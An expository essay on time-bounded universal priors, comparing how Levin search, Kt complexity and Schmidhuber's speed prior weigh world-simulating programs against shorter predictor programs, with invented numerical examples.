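# Time-Bounded Universal Priors: Do They Return the World or a Short Predictor of It?

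## What a universal prior is, and where running time comes in

A universal prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data before any data is seen, by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced the sequence. Short programs get more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as a general theory of inductive inference, which is reasoning from what has been observed to what has not, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous mathematical form around 1970. A time-bounded universal prior also gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. A search under such a prior may end with a program that simulates the process behind the data, or with one that only forecasts the data. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to learn facts about the world by examining the program the search selects.

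### Programs and their lengths

Here, a program is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a machine reads as instructions. The data are also a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode any text, picture or instrument reading. A universal machine can run any other machine's programs once it has read an opening string that makes it imitate that machine. A laptop is a universal machine except that its memory is limited. When it runs a Python interpreter, it behaves like a machine whose native language is Python, so the interpreter is the opening string.

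The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million-bit string that consists of 01 repeated 500,000 times has a complexity of perhaps a hundred, because a program for it needs an instruction to repeat, the pattern 01, and the number 500,000, which takes 19 bits to write. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves.

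These lengths depend on the machine. Moving a program from one universal machine to another adds at most the length of an interpreter, so a string's complexities on the two machines differ by no more than a constant that is the same for every string. This is reassuring only if the machine is chosen before the data. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that someone who already has a particular string can choose two machines on which its complexities differ by any amount. For example, one machine could have the string built into its hardware, so that a one-bit program prints it. A count of bits is therefore meaningful only on a universal machine fixed in advance, with no such data hidden in its design.

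### The Solomonoff prior

Suppose somebody feeds a universal machine random input, tossing a fair coin for each bit. The machine reads its input bit by bit and writes its output bit by bit, never erasing. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Since a particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ),

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

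To avoid double counting, each program in the sum ends at the last bit the machine has read when it finishes writing x. A program ten bits shorter than another has 1,024 times the weight.

Bayes' rule turns M into a predictor. The probability that the next bit is b, given that x has come so far, is M(xb) divided by M(x). As an invented example, let exactly three programs fit the data 0101: one of five bits that continues with 0, and two, of eight and nine bits, that continue with 1. Their weights are 16/512, 2/512 and 1/512, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/19, or about 84%. If a 1 arrives instead, the five-bit program drops out for good and the eight-bit program holds two thirds of the remaining weight. Learning consists of nothing more than this. (On a real universal machine some programs print x and then fall silent, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to a little less than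 one. Rescaling repairs that.)

Solomonoff's central result is that the predictions of M converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data (as stated in Hutter, 2003, *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*). The reason is easiest to see when the data come from a deterministic program of length ℓ. That program always stays in the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−ℓ), however long x grows. Each time M assigns a probability of one half or less to the bit that actually comes next, M(x) shrinks by at least half. This can therefore happen at most ℓ times, so at most 500 times for a 500-bit program, even in an infinite run. For random sources, a similar argument bounds how much worse M's predictions are overall than predictions made with the true probabilities.

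### What M leaves out

Running time is not part of the definition. A 300-bit program that needs 10^100 steps to print the data gets the same weight as a 300-bit program that needs a millisecond. The lack of a time limit also makes M impossible to compute. Computing it exactly would require knowing whether each program that is still running will ever print the data, and no algorithm can determine that in general. We can only approximate M(x) from below, by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the data. The estimate never decreases, but we can't tell how far below M(x) it still is.

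Predictions are harder to approximate, because each is the quotient of two such estimates and may rise or fall. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, located several versions of M on the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks degrees of uncomputability. The practical consequence, according to Sterkenburg, is that the approximate predictions eventually converge, but at no stage is the next one guaranteed to be better than the last.

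An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 implies that any computable substitute for M must fail on some computable data. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Putnam's sequence takes at least as long to compute as the predictor's own forecasts, which suggests giving up some ability to predict data that are slow to produce. A prior that penalizes running time does this, and in return it may be computable.

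### Two readings of M

M, described so far as a sum over programs that print the data, is also a mixture, a weighted average of probability distributions that each assign odds to the next bit. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same class of priors. Earlier proofs had shown agreement only up to a constant factor. The key step is to split each program for the universal machine into a name for some machine and an input for that machine, then group the programs by name. Random input to the named machine produces a probability distribution over outputs, and the length of the name determines that distribution's weight in the mixture. These distributions are the ones an algorithm can approximate from below, a somewhat wider class than the computable ones.

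The readings give the same numbers, but "program" means something different in each. Consider a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A program that prints the tosses contains a short description of the coin, followed by about 469 bits that encode the individual results. In the mixture, the hypothesis is the coin alone, and it gives a typical record a probability of about 2^(−469). Either way, the total is the length of the coin's description plus about 469 bits. Those 469 bits serve as correction bits, the extra bits a program needs to fix its wrong predictions so that its output matches the data exactly.

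The equivalence also means that choosing a machine amounts to choosing the mixture's weights. If the source is computable, the effect of this choice on predictions vanishes in the long run, but its effect on actions may not. Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions, misbehave drastically.

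### World programs and predictor programs

One program that produces a harbour's record of water levels simulates the sun, the moon, the earth and its oceans, and reads off the level at the gauge. This is a world program, meaning that it simulates the process behind the data and reads the data off the simulation. Another program adds up a few dozen regular waves with heights and timings fitted to past records, which is how tide tables are made. This is a predictor program, meaning that it produces the data without simulating the process behind them. To "return the world" is to return a world program.

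M sums over programs and doesn't return any one of them. Both tide programs stay in the sum for as long as both fit the data, and if they agree forever, their relative weight never changes. If the world program is 40 bits longer than the other, it has about a trillionth of the other's weight, however much data arrives. The convergence theorem holds whichever program has more weight. Asking what comes back makes sense only when somebody has to choose one program or asks where most of the weight lies. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) include this choice in their set-up. An agent picks a program and suffers a loss, which may depend only on the program's predictions or on which program it picked. Where only predictions matter, they write, the program is a representation of a prediction "and not really a hypothesis".

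A realist about these programs hopes that the heaviest one simulates the actual world, as it should if the laws of physics are as short as they seem to be, since short programs carry the most weight. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) sets out a theorem that appears to help. Let W be a computable world containing an observer, and let K be the complexity of the distribution of that observer's data. Then with probability at least 2^(−K), data drawn from a rescaled M behave in the long run as if they came from W. This makes simple worlds the likely ones. But K is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the distribution of the data, and simulating W step by step is only one way to do that. McQueen and Müller also disagree about realism, since one is a realist and the other an idealist. The idealist builds on this theorem while denying that any external world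 exists at the fundamental level, which would be hard to do if the theorem settled the matter.

An instrumentalist treats a program as a device for predicting the next bit. Much of the case for M can be made on this view. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, distinguishes a method that succeeds whatever process generates the data from a method that does not do much worse than any rival method, whatever the data turn out to be. If M is understood as the second kind of method, the members of the mixture are competing forecasters, and none of them has to be true.

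Researchers disagree about how much the theory justifies. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) holds that Solomonoff completed the Bayesian framework by supplying a universal choice of hypotheses and prior. Sterkenburg accepts the convergence theorem and little beyond it. M converges because it gives every hypothesis in the class some fixed share of weight, and a mixture with quite different weights would converge too. The proof does not rely on the preference for short programs, so the theorem cannot justify Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. This seems right about the long run. Over a finite stretch, the weights do matter because they limit how many mistakes a predictor can make before it settles, but the theory does not determine which weights to use.

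The realist must therefore also assume that, on a plain machine, the true process has a shorter program than any rival that predicts equally well. That may often be true, but it is a claim about program length in bits, and one has to check it for each source. Once the prior penalizes running time, the assumption also concerns how many steps the programs take.

### Three ways to charge for time

A logarithmic time penalty treats each doubling of a program's running time as equivalent to a fixed number of extra bits of length. In the most common version that number is one, and the program's total penalty, called Kt, is its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Levin search, which runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length, has this penalty built in. A hard time cap excludes every program that runs longer than a set limit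 and adds no time penalty to the others. Sterkenburg describes a bound on the number of steps as the usual way of approximating M, but objects that any computable method counts as such an approximation for some choice of machine and bound. A penalty per unit of resource adds a fixed amount for each step, so doubling the running time doubles the penalty.

An example with invented figures shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a world program is 1,000 bits long and needs 10^30 steps, while a predictor program that fits the same data is 1,200 bits long and needs 10^12 steps.

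| Charge for time | World program | Predictor program | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits | World, by 200 bits |
| Logarithmic | about 1,100 bits | about 1,240 bits | World, by about 140 bits |
| Hard cap at 10^20 steps | excluded | 1,200 bits | Predictor |
| One bit per 10^12 steps | about 10^18 bits | 1,201 bits | Predictor, by about 10^18 bits |

A logarithmic penalty on running time is mild. A predictor 200 bits longer than the simulation would have to run 2^200 (about 10^60) times faster to get the same prior weight.

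The rules also diverge as data accumulate. Suppose the predictor needs one correction bit for every thousand bits of data, while the world program makes no mistakes and takes the same time over each bit. After a billion bits, the predictor has needed a million correction bits, while the logarithmic penalty on the world program has grown by about thirty bits. Under that penalty, the world program eventually gets more weight, however slow it is. With a fixed penalty per step, the correction bits and the time penalties both grow in proportion to the data, so the world program eventually gets more weight only if the penalty for its extra steps on a thousand bits of data is less than one bit. If a hard cap excludes the world program, the predictor's mistakes don't affect the comparison.

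Given a data source, a universal machine fixed in advance and a particular penalty for running time, does the program that fits the data with the smallest total of length and time penalty turn out to be a world program or a predictor program, and by how many bits?

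## Levin search and the first program that fits

One can find the program with the smallest total of length and time penalty by running every program, in an order that reaches those with small totals early. Leonid Levin published a procedure of this kind in 1973 for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as factoring, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Levin search gives each program of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the computing time and stops when some program's answer passes the check. When the task is to explain data, the check compares the program's output with the data.

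### The search, phase by phase

Running infinitely many programs side by side is awkward, so textbooks divide the search into phases. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe this version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also uses:

1. Start with i = 1.
2. Run every program of length L up to i, from its beginning, for 2^(i−L) steps.
3. Compare the outputs with the data. If one matches, stop and return that program.
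4. Otherwise add one to i and go back to step 2.

In phase 10, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 7-bit program gets 8 steps and a 3-bit program gets 128. In phase 11 these allowances double, and 11-bit programs get their first step. A program stuck in an endless loop can't stall the search, because its allowance runs out.

A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes in the first phase i whose allowance of 2^(i−L) steps is at least t. This is the smallest whole number i that is at least L + log2(t), the program's Kt value. The search therefore returns the program with the lowest Kt value, up to rounding. If two programs' Kt values round up to the same whole number, both finish in the same phase, and the search returns whichever it runs first.

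The total work is easy to bound. On a machine where every program marks its own end, no program is the beginning of another, and the shares 2^(−L) of all programs add up to at most one. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to i take fewer than 2^(i+1). For a program whose Kt value is a whole number, the total is below 2 × 2^L × t. If Kt is not a whole number, rounding up to the next phase can at most double this bound. The factor 2^L comes from not knowing in advance which program to run. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, points out that this factor is typically large, and that t has to include the time for checking the answer.

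### A short slow program against a long quick one

Take two invented programs that print the same data. Program A has 20 bits and needs 2^30 steps, about a billion. Program B has 45 bits and needs 2^10 steps, or 1,024. (The data can't be longer than 1,024 bits, then, if the machine writes at most one bit per step.)

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 45 bits |
| Running time | 2^30 steps | 2^10 steps |
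| Kt cost | 50 | 55 |
| Allowance in phase 50 | 2^30 steps | 2^5 steps |
| Total search work to reach it | under 2^51 steps | under 2^56 steps |

In phase 50, A gets exactly the billion steps it needs, while B gets 32 steps and is cut off. B would finish in phase 55, but by then the search has stopped and returned A, which runs about a million times longer than B.

Of the roughly 2^51 steps in the search, A's own runs account for about 2^31, or one in a million. Nearly all the rest are spent on programs that don't fit. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates the search has to try, and each doubling of running time doubles how long it has to try them for, so either one doubles the total work. B's 25 extra bits multiply the work by about 33 million, while A's longer running time multiplies it by only about a million. Finding A therefore takes about a thirty-second of the work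 of finding B, which corresponds to the five-bit difference in Kt.

Stopping at the first program that fits saves only search time. Someone who wanted to run the result many times might do better to continue searching for B until phase 55. After about 65 million runs, the time saved by running B would make up for the extra time spent finding it.

If A simulates the process behind the data and B is a forecasting formula, Levin search returns A, the world program. A logarithmic time penalty tends to favor the simulation whenever its program is short. But A's margin here is only five bits. If the penalty were 1.25 bits per doubling of runtime instead of one, the two programs would tie at 57.5 bits, and at any higher rate the search would return B.Keeping the original penalty but switching to a machine with part of B's formula built in could also shorten B by more than five bits.

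A hard time cap can reverse the result, so whoever sets the cap chooses between the simulation and the formula. With any cap from 2^10 steps to just below 2^30, B can finish and A can't, so a search for the shortest program under the cap returns B, unless a program shorter than B also finishes in time. Raising the cap to 2^30 lets A finish, and with no further penalty for running time, A then wins by the full 25 bits.

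### Fifty bits of pi, and a million

That example kept the data fixed, but the amount of data also affects which program wins. Suppose the data are the first n binary digits of pi. One program contains the digits and prints them in n steps. It is n + 30 bits long, with the extra 30 bits used for the print instruction and a marker of where the digits end. Another program computes pi, is 200 bits long and needs 10n² steps. These figures are also invented, but different ones would only shift the value of n at which the winner changes.

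| Data | Kt cost of literal copy | Kt cost of generating program | Cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bits | about 86 | about 215 | Copy, by about 129 bits |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,050 | about 243 | Generator, by about 999,800 bits |

Given 50 bits of data, the search returns the copy. From about 180 bits, or 54 decimal digits, it returns the generator instead. Each further bit of data lengthens the copy by one bit, while the generator's score grows only with the logarithm of its running time. At a million bits, the generator takes 10^13 steps, which add only 43 bits to its length of 200.

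A program that just stores a literal copy of the data is the extreme case of a predictor program, and it doesn't predict the next bit. So a search on very little data returns a program that is useless for both predicting the data and describing the world, however good the prior. The digits of pi and the outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a hidden seed look random to ordinary statistical tests, and the pattern shows only in the much shorter program that generates them.

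Levin search will probably find a crude generator first. Suppose a sophisticated method computes a million bits in 10^9 steps and a crude one takes 10^13. The faster running time lowers the sophisticated method's Kt by about 13 bits, but its formulas probably take more than 13 extra bits to write down, which would leave the crude method with the lower Kt.

Reaching a Kt value of 243 could take up to 2^245 steps, more than 10^73, which no physical computer will ever perform. The calculation shows which program the ranking puts first. A practical search for patterns in a million bits needs a better starting point than a bare list of all programs.

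### An exact fit does not fix the next bit

A search that stops at its first match has tested that program only against past data. For any data x and any continuation, some program prints x followed by that continuation. For example, an instruction added to program A could make it print only zeros from bit 1,001 onwards. Such modified versions are longer than A because they must specify where the change happens, so the search normally reaches A first. Coincidental fits are also rare, because few strings have a program much shorter than themselves. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation when a 20-bit program prints 1,000 bits of data, but a plausible one when it prints only 22.

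A program may also print the data x and halt. If a match requires the output to be exactly x, the winning program has to specify where x ends, and it predicts nothing beyond that point. If the output only has to begin with x, the winning program may continue past x and so give a forecast, but it may also output nothing more.

The difference matters for prediction. Comparing the lengths of the shortest halting programs for x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 is an unreliable way to predict the next bit. Any program that prints x and halts can be turned into a program for either string with a small, fixed addition, so the two lengths differ by at most a constant that depends on the machine. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) constructs a universal machine on which the string ending in 1 always has the shorter program, by exactly one bit, so the rule predicts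 1 whatever the data.

If programs can keep producing output after they reproduce the data, the simplest rule is to use the returned program's next output as the forecast. Suppose a 500-bit program generates the data, and the search always returns the shortest program that still fits, ignoring running time. Each wrong forecast eliminates the program that made it, and at most 2^500 programs are as short as the generating one, so there can be at most 2^500 errors. The Solomonoff prior M makes at most 500 errors here. Under Levin search, even the 2^500 limit may not hold, because the generating program's Kt value rises as the data lengthen and its running time grows, so the search can keep returning longer programs instead.

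Random data cause a different failure. A single program gives each next bit a probability of zero or one, so its forecasts can never converge to the probability of one half that a fair coin requires.

### The shortest program against the mixture

A more careful rule still uses shortest programs, but finds one for each possible next bit. The monotone complexity of x, written Km(x), is the length of the shortest program, halting or not, whose output begins with x. The rule compares Km(x0) with Km(x1) and favours the bit with the lower value. For a numerical forecast, it replaces M(x), the sum over all fitting programs, with the largest term in that sum, m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)).

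The logarithms of m and M never differ by more than about twice the logarithm of Km(x), and on typical data from any computable source they differ by no more than a constant. But a forecast is a quotient of two such values, and Hutter (2003) showed in *Sequence Prediction based on Monotone Complexity* that the quotients can differ even when the values are close, so m need not predict nearly as well as M.

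If a deterministic program generates the data, the quotient m(x1)/m(x), or m(x0)/m(x) if the next bit is 0, equals one for the bit that actually comes next, except at most as many times as the program has bits. The value for the other bit can also be high. Under M, the values for 0 and 1 can't add up to more than one, so a high value for the right bit forces the other down, but under m they can both be one if x0 and x1 each have a program no longer than the shortest program for x. For a sequence with a 500-bit description, Hutter's 2003 bound does not rule out a value of one for the wrong bit during the first 2^500 steps.

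The 2005 paper shows that this can happen. It constructs a machine on which one 64-bit program prints zeros forever, while nearly every other 64-bit string is a program that prints zeros up to a position unique to it and then switches to ones. If the data are all zeros, then at every position up to 2^64 − 2 some 64-bit program predicts a switch to ones, and it is the same length as the program that predicts more zeros. Program length alone can't distinguish them, and Hutter counts 2^64 − 2 errors on about the simplest sequence possible. The machine is universal and not especially strange, since it can run any program for an ordinary machine after a 64-bit prefix.

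The mixture M predicts well on the same machine. At each position, only one of these programs predicts an immediate switch, and all those with later switching points predict another zero. At the start, the programs predicting zero together outweigh the one predicting a switch by about 2^64 to one. The probabilities M assigns to wrong bits sum to about 44 over the whole stretch.

For random sources, m fails on every machine because its quotients can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If the true probability of a 1 is 3/8, every forecast is off by at least 1/8, however much data arrives. Rescaling the two values to add up to one leaves different gaps between the possible forecasts, and Hutter found sources whose probabilities lie in those gaps. For some choice of three actions and their losses, a decision-maker who relies on m can lose almost a fifth more than necessary at every step. Hutter does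 not suggest that m fails on sequences that occur in practice, and mild extra assumptions about the source may be enough to make it work.

In *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Vitányi and Li (2000) wrote that the best prediction weighs all programs, but they also derived a corollary that choosing the continuation that compresses best is a good method in the long run. Hutter (2005) called that conclusion wrong. The underlying theorem holds only up to a constant factor, which can turn a forecast of one half into a forecast of one quarter.

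Stopping at the first match also discards information in the A and B example. If each program had a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Kt value, A would have 32 times the weight of B. If the two disagreed about the next bit, a mixture of them would give A's forecast a probability of 32/33, about 97%. First-match search gives it 100% because it stops before finding B. This may be acceptable to a reader who wants one program to examine, but it means the convergence theorem for M gives no guarantee about the program the search returns.

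### Solomonoff's search with a deadline

In the 1980s, Ray Solomonoff saw that Levin's method could be used for induction, and gave it a different stopping rule. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), a 1985 paper that went online much later, starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize but its own price and its own chance p of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before the first win should take the bets in order of chance per dollar, highest first. If trying a candidate takes time t instead of money, the right order is by t/p, smallest first.

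If p = 2^(−L), then t/p is 2^L × t, whose logarithm is the Kt cost. Levin's order therefore finds an answer soonest on average, provided that 2^(−L) is the chance that an L-bit program is correct. Levin had proved only that his search is within some constant factor of the best possible time. Solomonoff put the factor at two when the probabilities contain everything known about the problem, and at four when the searcher may revise them along the way. The argument is about the time to the first success, and it depends on the searcher being able to recognise one.

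Solomonoff observed that in induction, nobody can know that a theory is the best possible, only that it is the best found so far. He therefore treated induction as an optimisation problem with a time limit. The search tries candidates in the same order, but it continues past the first that fits until time runs out, then returns the best it has found. Any real regularity in the data allows a shorter code, so candidates can be judged by how short a code they give.

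This changes which program the search returns. An invented third program, C, has 15 bits and needs 2^38 steps, so its Kt cost is 53. First-match search stops at A in phase 50 and never reaches C. A search with a deadline after phase 53 replaces A with C, and one that continues through phase 55 also finds B but rejects it because it is longer than C. Running time now determines only whether the search finds a program before the deadline. As the deadline gets later, the result approaches the shortest program that fits. If the true process has the shortest description, this favours a world program even more than the Kt ranking does.

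Solomonoff also wanted the probabilities to improve with experience, so that pieces of past solutions would get short codes and turn up sooner in later searches. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports a working system of this type. After practising on simpler tasks, the system found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

### A program that is both short and fast

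A is short and B is fast, but speed does not always require extra length. Hutter's 2002 paper proves this for functions with unlimited inputs and for endless sequences such as the digits of pi. His algorithm starts from any program that specifies the function, however slow. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program computes the same function within a certain time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the given input, and the remaining 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

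The total time is at most five times the time limit of the fastest such program, plus a constant multiple of the time needed to calculate that limit, plus a constant time for finding the proof. The search routine itself has a fixed length. Attaching it to the shortest program provably equivalent to the specification gives a program that is within a constant number of bits of the shortest and, for large enough inputs, nearly as fast as the fastest. The restriction to proven programs is essential because Manuel Blum had shown that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones.

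Hutter's construction blurs the line between world programs and predictor programs. Suppose the specification is a slow simulation of the world and a quick formula provably gives the same outputs. Hutter's program then contains the simulation as text, but on long runs it spends nearly all its time on the formula. It therefore runs mostly as a predictor, even though its code includes a world program.

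For finite records of realistic size, however, the outcome depends on the constants. Finding a proof of 1,000 bits may take more than 10^300 steps. A Kt ranking also counts the routine's own length, so a 1,000-bit routine improves a program's rank only if it makes the program more than 2^1000 times faster, and it would not help A or B.

### When a trained model sets the order

A program's length in bits is a poor guide to how early a search should try it. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) prove a bound for a search that instead uses probabilities from a trained model, such as a large language model. If the model gives a solving program probability m, the search takes at most 1/m times as long as running that program alone, up to a constant for simulating it. Levin's factor 2^L is the special case m = 2^(−L). With this learned measure of length, a program's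 Kt becomes the logarithm of its running time plus its code length under the model, −log2(m).

Each bit that training removes from a solution's code halves the time needed to find it. The base-2 logarithm of the speed-up therefore equals the number of bits saved, which measures the information the training data carry about the solution. Suppose that training cuts B's code from 45 bits to 35 and leaves A's at 20. The search now returns B, which it reaches in phase 45 instead of phase 55.

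The earlier result therefore depended on an untrained ordering of programs. A model trained on physics simulators will tend to give shorter codes to world programs, while one trained on curve fits and lookup tables will tend to favor predictors. In effect, training replaces the universal machine with another one. This is legitimate if the training data exclude the record to be explained, but a program's length in bits then measures how much it differs from the training data as much as how simple it is.

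Achille and Soatto also show that the logarithm of the speed-up from training can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If solutions came from the universal prior itself, which has a very short definition, past examples would almost never help. Training is useful when the world contains a great many reusable facts, and only if time matters. With no penalty for taking longer, a system can reach a perfect score by trying everything and doesn't need to learn.

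Drawing programs from a model and running each to completion can take infinitely long on average, even if every program halts, because a few very slow programs dominate the average. Achille and Soatto prove that drawing each program in proportion to its probability divided by its running time avoids this. Someone who tries one guess at a time must therefore estimate how long a program will run as well as how likely it is to succeed.

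All these theorems assume a checker that recognises a correct answer, such as a proof verifier or a set of tests for code. For past data, the only available checker compares a program's output with those data. Program A, program B and the literal copy all pass. Training can change which one the search finds first, but the theorems don't establish which one will predict the next bit correctly.

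## Schmidhuber's speed prior and its predictions about physics

Levin search stops at the first program that fits the data. Schmidhuber dropped the stopping rule and used the same schedule to compute every possible universe. This gave him a prior that assigns lower probability to universes that take longer to compute, from which he drew unusual predictions about radioactive decay, the lifespan of the universe and quantum computers.

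### From all universes to the fastest way of computing them

In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Schmidhuber (1997) imagined a Great Programmer who runs all computable universes on one big computer. Each universe is a sequence of states, one per clock tick, and each state is a finite string. The first program in an alphabetical list gets every second step of the computer, the next program gets every second step of those left over, and so on. Each universe eventually gets all the steps it needs. The program that runs all the universes this way is very short. A program for one particular universe is usually longer, because it has to encode all of that universe's noise.

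Running time played no part in Schmidhuber's 1997 account. The Great Programmer "does not worry about computation time", and the inhabitants of a universe can't notice how long the computer takes between two ticks. Schmidhuber used a universal prior that did not penalize slow programs to ask whether a short program runs our universe. He concluded that one probably does, since our history could have been much noisier than it is.

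The alphabetical schedule is extremely wasteful, though. Over a million binary programs come before a typical 20-bit one, which therefore gets less than one step in 2^1,000,000. Levin's schedule gives it about one step in a million. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adopted Levin's phases and called the procedure FAST. FAST has no data to match, so it records whatever the programs print in each phase and then starts the next phase. It prints each universe as quickly as the fastest program for that universe would alone, except for a slowdown factor that doesn't depend on the length of the history.

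Schmidhuber justifies FAST by arguing that a sensible programmer with large but limited resources, who wanted to run all universes or search them for something in particular, would pick the fastest method. An inhabitant of one of these universes can't tell which phase the computation has reached, but should consider later phases less likely because they take more computation. Schmidhuber presents this as plausible, and nothing in physics directly supports it. A later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, gives the more everyday motive that most files on a computer took microseconds to compute, a few took hours and very few took days. This is true of files, but the people who own the computers have to pay for electricity, and a similar limit may not apply to whatever computes a universe.

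### How the prior charges for time and length

Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so the speed prior gives it half the probability. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, calls the result S. The name S_Fast comes from Filan and colleagues, who write it as

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × (Σ 2^(−L(p))),

where the outer sum runs over the phases i and the inner one over the programs p that print x in phase i.

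A string that first appears in phase i gets its weight from that phase and later ones, whose probabilities add up to 2 × 2^(−i). FAST reaches phase i after roughly 2^i steps, so all the strings that need more than t steps have a combined prior probability of 1/t, up to a constant factor. Schmidhuber postulates this property and derives the halving of phase probabilities from it. The postulate is a choice, since 1/t² or 1/√t would also make universes that take long to compute unlikely.

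A random procedure called GUESS shows how the prior weights a single program. GUESS tosses a coin until it lands heads and, if that takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs the universal machine. Whenever the machine needs another bit of its program, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the budget. Each extra bit of length therefore halves the program's probability twice, once because the coin has to supply the right bit and once because the initial budget has to be twice as large.

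Filan and colleagues turned this into a formula. A program of L bits that prints x in t steps first succeeds in the phase numbered about L + log2(t). There it contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−L), or about 2^(−2L)/t, and all the later phases together add the same amount again. Up to a constant factor, then,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2L)/t, summed over the programs that print x.

"Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors" introduces a variant, S_Kt, which sums 2^(−L)/t over the programs that output a given string, where L is a program's length and t is its running time. Length counts only once, so each program's weight is 2^(−(L + log₂ t)), and L + log₂ t is the quantity minimized in the definition of Kt complexity.

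### A speed prior that prefers the slow program

Program A from the Levin search example is 20 bits long and takes 2^30 steps, and program B is 45 bits long and takes 2^10 steps. The three priors weigh them as follows, ignoring constant factors.

| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−20) | 2^(−45) | 25 bits |
| S_Kt | 2^(−50) | 2^(−55) | 5 bits |
| S_Fast | 2^(−70) | 2^(−100) | 30 bits |

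M, which ignores speed, gives the short, slow program A an advantage of a factor of 2^25. S_Fast, a speed prior, gives A a larger advantage, a factor of 2^30, because its second penalty on length adds 25 bits to A's lead while its time penalty removes only 20.

In general, suppose one program is e bits longer than another and 2^d times faster. M favours the shorter program by e bits, and S_Fast favours it by 2e − d bits. S_Fast therefore favours the shorter program more strongly than M does when d is less than e, meaning that each extra bit of length less than doubles the speed. Levin search also returns the shorter program under that condition. If d lies between e and 2e, S_Fast still prefers the shorter program, but less strongly than M does. It prefers the faster program only when d exceeds 2e. For S_Fast to prefer B, B would have to run more than 2^50 (about 10^15) times faster than A.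 Making the late phases rarer wouldn't help B. If each phase had a quarter of the previous one's probability instead of half, A's lead would grow to 35 bits, because A finishes in an earlier phase.

The name suits the prior better when the data go on without end. Suppose some program prints the first n bits of an endless sequence in f(n) steps. Schmidhuber proved that the programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) lose their whole share of the weight as n increases. For example, let a 20-bit program need n² steps and a 45-bit program n steps. Under S_Fast the short program starts 50 bits ahead and loses one bit each time the data double, so the quick program overtakes it after 2^50 bits, or about 140 terabytes. Under M the 25-bit gap would never change. (S_Kt shares this property as well as the 1/t property, as Filan and colleagues proved.)

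In the application to physics, x is the entire history of a universe, state by state. Any program that prints x must print the whole world, so the prior returns a world by construction. The only open question is how short the program is and how quickly it runs. But if x is a record made inside the universe, such as a camera feed, a program can print it and skip whatever the camera doesn't see.

### Predictions about noise

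The predictions also depend on the assumption that a program computes the universe deterministically. Konrad Zuse, an early computer builder, proposed this in 1969. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's, which required only that the probabilities be computable.

According to Schmidhuber, a short and fast pseudorandom generator should determine when a neutron decays, though most physicists consider the timing random. The generator may also link the decays of neutrons that are far apart. It can't be too trivial, or the universe might be too simple to contain observers. Such a generator should also determine the outcomes of measurements on entangled particles, which are correlated over any distance. Among the outcomes that quantum theory allows, we should mostly see those that a short and fast program computes.

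Part of this prediction restates the assumption, since a deterministic universe has no true randomness. A rough calculation, which is not in Schmidhuber's papers, shows what the prior adds. Suppose the laws of physics take L bits to write down, n random events occur, a generator that can replace them takes 500 bits, and all the programs run for the same time t.

- Under M, a program that spells out n outcomes weighs 2^(−L−n). There are 2^n such programs, one for each possible noisy history, and together they weigh 2^(−L). The program with the generator weighs 2^(−L−500), so M expects real noise, by 500 bits.
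- Under S_Fast, the noisy histories together weigh 2^(−2L−n)/t and the generator's history weighs 2^(−2L−1000)/t. Once there have been more than 1,000 events, the generator is ahead, and every further event doubles its lead.
- Under S_Kt, the totals are 2^(−L)/t and 2^(−L−500)/t. Real noise stays 500 bits ahead, just as under M.

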